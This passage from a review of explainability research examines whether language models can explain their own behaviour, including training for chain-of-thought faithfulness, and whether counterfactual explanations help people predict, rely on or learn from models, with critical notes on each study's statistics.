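Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from general information about the subject. They gave the predictors explanations written by other models that had reached the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger. They conclude that models benefit from privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

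Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access in another way and found none. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same set of about 24,000 examples to predict how edits to a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour. Qwen was no better at predicting itself than Llama was. The result was the same when both models were trained to predict Llama. A narrower study by Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same pair of models, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their own study did not.

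The findings of Mayne and colleagues may be compatible with those of Karvonen and colleagues. A model that diagnoses heart disease will probably draw on the same beliefs about heart disease when it explains the diagnosis. Another model has different beliefs, so its explanation will be less informative about the first model's diagnosis, but it could learn the first model's habits from thousands of examples. On this account, a model's own explanation is informative because the same network produced both the answer and the explanation, and the model does not need to observe its own processing.

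### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training doesn't reward models for predicting themselves, developers could add training that does. In most attempts, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and then remove it to see whether the answer changes. They can then train a model to acknowledge the hint in its reasoning only when it affected the answer. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts took this approach in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints, but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

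The improvement may have carried over so poorly because a planted hint is easy to learn to mention. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained models on the varied causes that their own experiments had found. In one form of training, the model sees its earlier response and a proposed edit, and predicts, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. The correct answers come from running the edits.

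This skill did carry over to planted hints, which were not part of the training. In one test, users asked for a moral judgement and added their own opinion, and the model had to say whether its judgement would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its judgement and 9 per cent of those where it had not. It did less well with hints in multiple-choice questions, where the corresponding figures were 83 and 53 per cent. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, also improved but still answered yes too rarely, doing so in only 11 per cent of the moral cases where the opinion had changed its judgement.

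Anyone who already has an edit in mind can test it on the model instead of asking for a prediction of its effect. A written explanation would be more useful because it could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that list causes and the edits that would demonstrate them. Qwen3.5-397B became better at recognising when a hint had influenced it, with accuracy rising from 59 to 68 per cent, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its judgement in the moral cases to the user's opinion about equally often whether or not the opinion had mattered (84 per cent of the time when it had and 82 per cent when it had not).

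Before training, the models' explanations helped neither weak nor strong predictors. Afterwards, they helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models wrote confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong, and a strong predictor that relied on them could abandon its own correct prediction. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results are less favourable than those of Mayne and colleagues because mistakes and odd behaviour in open-ended conversations are harder to explain than classifications of structured records.

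Training a model to explain itself also risks changing the behaviour it is meant to explain. The correct answers used in training describe the model as it was beforehand, so they become outdated if its behaviour shifts. In a further experiment with yes-or-no predictions, Karvonen and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B for departing from its original responses to ordinary prompts. This kept its behaviour almost unchanged but did not make its predictions more accurate. Developers could still use the penalty to add such training as the last stage of development, with little change to the model's other behaviour.

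## Whether these explanations help people

Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident after reading a language model's explanations, but hardly more accurate at predicting its answers. An explanation can therefore make people feel better about a model without helping them use it much better. Some experiments test whether people can predict the model's output. Others test whether people make better decisions with the model's help, follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong (appropriate reliance), or learn to do the task without the model. Many only ask people how satisfied they are.

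Most counterfactual explanation methods have not been tested with users. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on these explanations, in which only 21 per cent of the papers included any test with users and about 7 per cent tested specific properties of the method they proposed.

### Predicting the model

Warren, Keane and Byrne used a simulated app that classifies people as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on how much they drank and over how long, their weight and gender, and whether they had eaten. The 127 participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people, and after each prediction they saw the correct answer and a sentence about it. One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, for example that John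 was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then made 40 more predictions without feedback.

The table gives accuracy over both phases. The ratings for satisfaction and trust can range from 8 to 40.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
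| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group gave about four more correct answers out of 80 than the group given no explanation (p = 0.003). Warren and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.22, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. But their own averages and standard deviations give about 0.58, a medium effect by the usual conventions. The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the experiment does not show that counterfactuals help people predict the app better than causal explanations do.

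The ratings differed more, with counterfactuals scoring well above causal explanations for satisfaction (d = 0.76) and trust (d = 0.88), but not significantly above no explanation. The gap may therefore come as much from dislike of the causal explanations as from a liking for counterfactuals. The explanation that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units only repeats a number participants had already seen. The counterfactual adds that 3 units would not have put him over the limit, so the two explanations differ in content as well as form.

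Later experiments with the same app made the two kinds of explanation more alike in content by replacing the numbers with words such as "more" and "few". People still rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but those who read counterfactuals predicted the app's judgments no better than those who read causal explanations. In another of these experiments, participants imagined that the data described themselves and decided whether they would drive. Those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app slightly more often overall. They agreed more often when the app judged that they were under the limit, but less often when it judged that they were over it. Counterfactuals could have produced this pattern by making people more willing to drive, so the result is weak evidence that they understood the app better.

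### Decisions and reliance

A person who understands a model should be better at noticing its mistakes. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes on their insulin dose. Some participants received a rule, such as that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Others received two similar past situations, one in which the system's advice had been correct and one in which a different dose had been correct. A control group received no explanation.

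The researchers expected rules to improve understanding and decisions without being very persuasive, because a rule states a threshold but gives no reason to think the advice is right. They expected examples to be more persuasive but less helpful for understanding. Rules had a small positive effect on understanding. According to Warren and colleagues, rules helped participants identify the decisive feature and made them feel they understood the system, but neither kind of explanation helped them predict what the system would do. Neither improved decisions about the dose, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this is because each explanation covered only a single decision, not the system's general reasoning.

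An explanation that covers a range of cases might do better. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. Participants received no explanation, feature attributions, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives one changed input, such as a debt of 9,000 in the lending model. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values for each feature, such as any debt from 5,000 to 9,000.

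For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's estimate and an explanation before estimating the price themselves. People with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people with no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The improvement was 0.12 with point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and 0.10 with feature attributions (p = 0.163). The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues say that their results clearly show the superiority of intervals. The effects of interval and point counterfactuals were nearly the same size, even though only the first was statistically significant.

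It is also doubtful that this part of the experiment measured understanding, because participants could see the model's estimate and may have reduced their errors just by staying closer to it. For the next 20 houses, they predicted both the true price and the model's estimate before seeing the estimate or an explanation. The groups did not differ significantly on either prediction.

In the last part, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own for each of 30 houses. When they could see all ten features, the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group. The reported coefficient would multiply a person's odds of choosing the model by about 54, which is suspiciously large for an explanation that reduced errors so little. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the features.

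Relying on the model made sense here because people's own estimates tended to be worse. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether intervals help people decide when to reject its advice. Greater reliance is not a benefit in itself, since the insulin explanations made people follow bad advice.

### Learning by trial and error

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) studied learning with a game in which players feed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a model determined how much the pack grew or shrank. Plant 2 made the pack grow only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Players were not told this rule, but after every second round they saw which meals would have given better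 results.

One group saw the closest better meal. The other saw only meals from the model's training data, which were more plausible by the usual measure but tended to be further from what the player had chosen. The researchers expected players to learn more from the more plausible meals, because these would show what the data were like.

Instead, among the 74 players who passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest meals built up larger packs, although the groups differed significantly only in the last two rounds (d = 0.69 and 1.10). Averaged over the whole game, the difference was not significant (p = 0.112). Each round multiplied the existing pack, so a large difference at the end could have come from slightly better meals much earlier. The group with larger packs was no better at identifying which plants mattered. Its players classified an average of 2.9 of the five plants correctly,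 compared with 3.2 in the other group and 2.5 expected from guessing. Players in either group could do fairly well by copying the suggested meals without working out the rule.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that players can more easily compare their own meal with one close to it. They also point out that players knew nothing about the invented world, so they couldn't tell which meals were typical. A loan applicant does know something about incomes and debts, and an implausible combination might confuse or annoy her. The result is a good reason to doubt that plausible counterfactuals always teach better, but it doesn't give much support for using the closest ones for loans.

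Both groups in this experiment received counterfactuals, but Kuhl and colleagues report that the closest counterfactuals helped more than no explanation in a separate study with the same game. The exercise-selection experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is a stricter test of learning because participants made their last choices without help. There too, participants learned more from an explanation that compared two options than from a one-sided one.

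### Whether the standard measures match people's judgements

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually compare counterfactual methods by measures such as proximity and sparsity. To test whether these measures match people's judgments, Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 valid counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each was a table of the original and changed values, with the changes highlighted. Participants said whether the model's prediction seemed accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. About 24 people rated each explanation, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

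They compared this score with seven measures, including sparsity, proximity, closeness to the training data and diversity. Across all 85 explanations, six of the measures correlated with the score at less than 0.1 in absolute value. Only the trust score correlated significantly (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), and it accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in ratings. The trust score is high when a changed input is much closer to training cases with its new outcome than to those with any other outcome.

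It is unclear whether people liked explanations with high trust scores more or less. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number is a good rating unless the scale was reversed. Liedeker and colleagues do not report reversing it, yet they interpret high numbers as good ratings. The averages suggest that they did not reverse it. Understandability has the lowest average of the five questions, at 1.87. On the original scale, this means that people generally found the explanations understandable, as one would expect of a short table with the changes highlighted. If the scale was not reversed, explanations with higher trust scores received worse ratings.

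The same problem affects their conclusion that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. The measures correlated with ratings in different directions in the two datasets, so preferences seem to have differed, but which group preferred which kind of explanation depends on the coding.

Combining the measures did not help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average even the best kind predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the mean rating every time. This result does not depend on the direction of the scale. But each model had at most 30 explanations to learn from, and participants often disagreed, which limits how well any measure could predict their individual ratings. The study is good evidence that these measures cannot replace asking people, but it could reliably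 detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more in a single dataset, so it does not rule out a weaker relationship.

Part of the difficulty may be that people disagree about which changes are large. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to choose between pairs of changes, either of which would reverse a loan refusal. People chose the smaller change, measured by ordinary distance, about 63 per cent of the time. The researchers had also weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change, but these weights predicted choices worse than chance. One participant, for example, preferred moving from a private employer to a government job over borrowing less.

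In the main study, 41 people imagined that a lender had refused them credit and chose between pairs of changes. The researchers used each person's choices in a first session to estimate how hard that person found each feature to change. In a second session, participants chose between a change that was smaller when weighted by these estimates and one that was smaller by ordinary distance, and they preferred the first 80 per cent of the time. Interviewers also made the preferred change gradually larger until the participant rejected it. One person would not consider any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the numbers made no difference.

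Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose that people choose in two stages:

1. They reject any option that changes some feature by more than they find acceptable.
2. Among the remaining options, they choose the one with the smallest value of Σ_i w_i · |x_i − x′_i| / range_i, where w_i is how hard they find it to change feature i.

The earlier applicant has an income and savings of 20,000 each and could get a loan by raising either by 10,000. If the two features have the same range and she finds income twice as hard to change, the model predicts that she will choose to raise her savings. But if she cannot imagine saving more than another 5,000, she will reject that option at the first stage and choose to raise her income.

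The model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, or 84 per cent. These were the only cases out of 369 in which the participant found both options acceptable. They came from the same study that led to the model, so it still needs a test on new data. The model predicts which change people would choose to make, which may differ from the change that best explains the refusal.

### From how people explain to what helps them

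Researchers often expect counterfactual explanations to help because of how people explain things to one another. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People explain events by comparing them with alternatives.
2. People best understand the kind of explanation that they give themselves.
3. Counterfactual explanations of models are of this kind.
4. So counterfactual explanations will help people understand and use models.

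The evidence for the opening premise is mixed. Kuhl and colleagues cite research in which people spontaneously imagined how things could have gone differently, especially after bad or unexpected outcomes. A refused loan is often both bad and unexpected. But Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people who reflected on an imagined bad event gave twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. The annotators in the study by Eberle and colleagues also chose similar words whether or not the question named a foil.

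People give counterfactual explanations, but it is less clear that receiving them helps. Someone who says "I would have caught the train if I had left earlier" already knows how trains and timetables work, whereas a loan applicant doesn't know how the model works. A counterfactual may also take more effort to understand. Warren and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which people looked at several pictures when they heard a counterfactual, but only one when they heard a causal statement. Thinking about two possibilities could help people understand a decision more deeply, so Warren and colleagues expected counterfactuals to do better than causal explanations, but their experiment did not confirm this.

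Counterfactuals from an algorithm also differ from the ones people think of. According to Kuhl and colleagues, people tend to imagine changes to events that were recent, unusual or under someone's control. Warren and colleagues add that people do not spontaneously change continuous quantities such as time or speed. An algorithm that minimises distance does not follow these tendencies, and may well produce a counterfactual with a debt of 9,000 instead of 20,000. The third premise also does not account for the difference between contrasting outcomes and changing an input.

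Even if all three premises were true, we could not tell from the conclusion what kind of help to expect. People might find an explanation that resembles an ordinary human one pleasant to read and persuasive, and then follow bad advice more readily. The psychology is a good reason to run the experiments, but we still need their results to know whether the explanations help.

### Which experiments isolate the contrast

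To test whether a contrast itself helps people, an experiment should compare explanations of the same format and length that differ only in whether they use a foil. Most experiments on contrastive and counterfactual explanations test other things.

| Experiment | Explanations compared | Does it isolate the contrast? |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Counterfactual, causal or none | No. The counterfactual also gives a second value |
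| van der Waa and colleagues (insulin) | Rules, examples or none | No. Rules and examples both compare two doses |
| Röber and colleagues | Intervals, points, attributions or none | No. Format and content both vary |
| Kuhl and colleagues | Closest or plausible counterfactuals | No. Both groups receive counterfactuals |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Predicted or random foil | It isolates the choice of foil, but not whether there is one |
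| Yin and Neubig | Attributions with or without a foil | Yes, for attributions |

The app for drivers has only two possible answers, so its causal and counterfactual explanations have the same foil. The experiment could compare two ways of answering a question, but it could not test the effect of adding "rather than Q" to the question.

The two experiments that come closest to isolating the effect of the contrast, by Yin and Neubig and by Buçinca and colleagues, found only small effects of borderline significance. An older study by Lim and colleagues, cited by Van der Waa and colleagues, however, found that explanations of why a system behaved as it did improved understanding more than explanations of why it did not behave differently. This does not settle whether "why P rather than Q?" is a better question than "why P?", because an answer to "why not Q?" can leave out the reasons for P.

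The lending model would allow a better experiment because it can approve, refuse or refer an applicant. Researchers could tell one group which features favoured refusal over approval, and another which features raised the refusal score, in sentences of the same length. Both groups would then predict whether the model would approve other applicants. If the foil helps people select what matters, the first group should predict approvals better, but perhaps not referrals.

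### People and tasks left out

None of the experiments in this section that compare counterfactuals with something else tested experts at their own work. Van der Waa and colleagues recruited healthy people to imagine having diabetes, because patients' own experience might have influenced the results. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a patient who has managed her insulin for years may be much harder to persuade of a wrong dose. A loan officer who knows the usual reasons for refusal might learn more than a layperson would from a counterfactual that contradicts them. Liedeker and colleagues say their ratings most directly reflect laypeople's views.

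Averages may hide differences among laypeople as well. In the experiment on house prices, men made larger errors than women and relied less on the model. Röber and colleagues could not explain these differences by age, education or experience with AI, and they had not designed the study to investigate them.

These experiments also provide little evidence about whether any effects last. Warren and colleagues tested people within a session of about 28 minutes, and the alien game took about 14 minutes on average. Choudhury and colleagues held two sessions, but used the second to study preferences rather than what people remembered. The decisions also had no real consequences for participants. The loan refusals were imaginary, so the study could not show whether anyone would carry out the change they chose, or whether it would get them a loan.

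The Court of Justice said the right to an explanation is mainly meant to let people contest decisions. To contest a refusal, someone has to recognise that the model used a wrong fact or treated her unfairly. The experiments on alcohol limits, insulin, house prices and aliens tested other tasks, and did not ask participants to look for unfair decisions. Warren and colleagues do cite some evidence that explanations can help with this. In one study, counterfactual explanations helped people spot unfairness in individual cases better than other kinds of explanation did.
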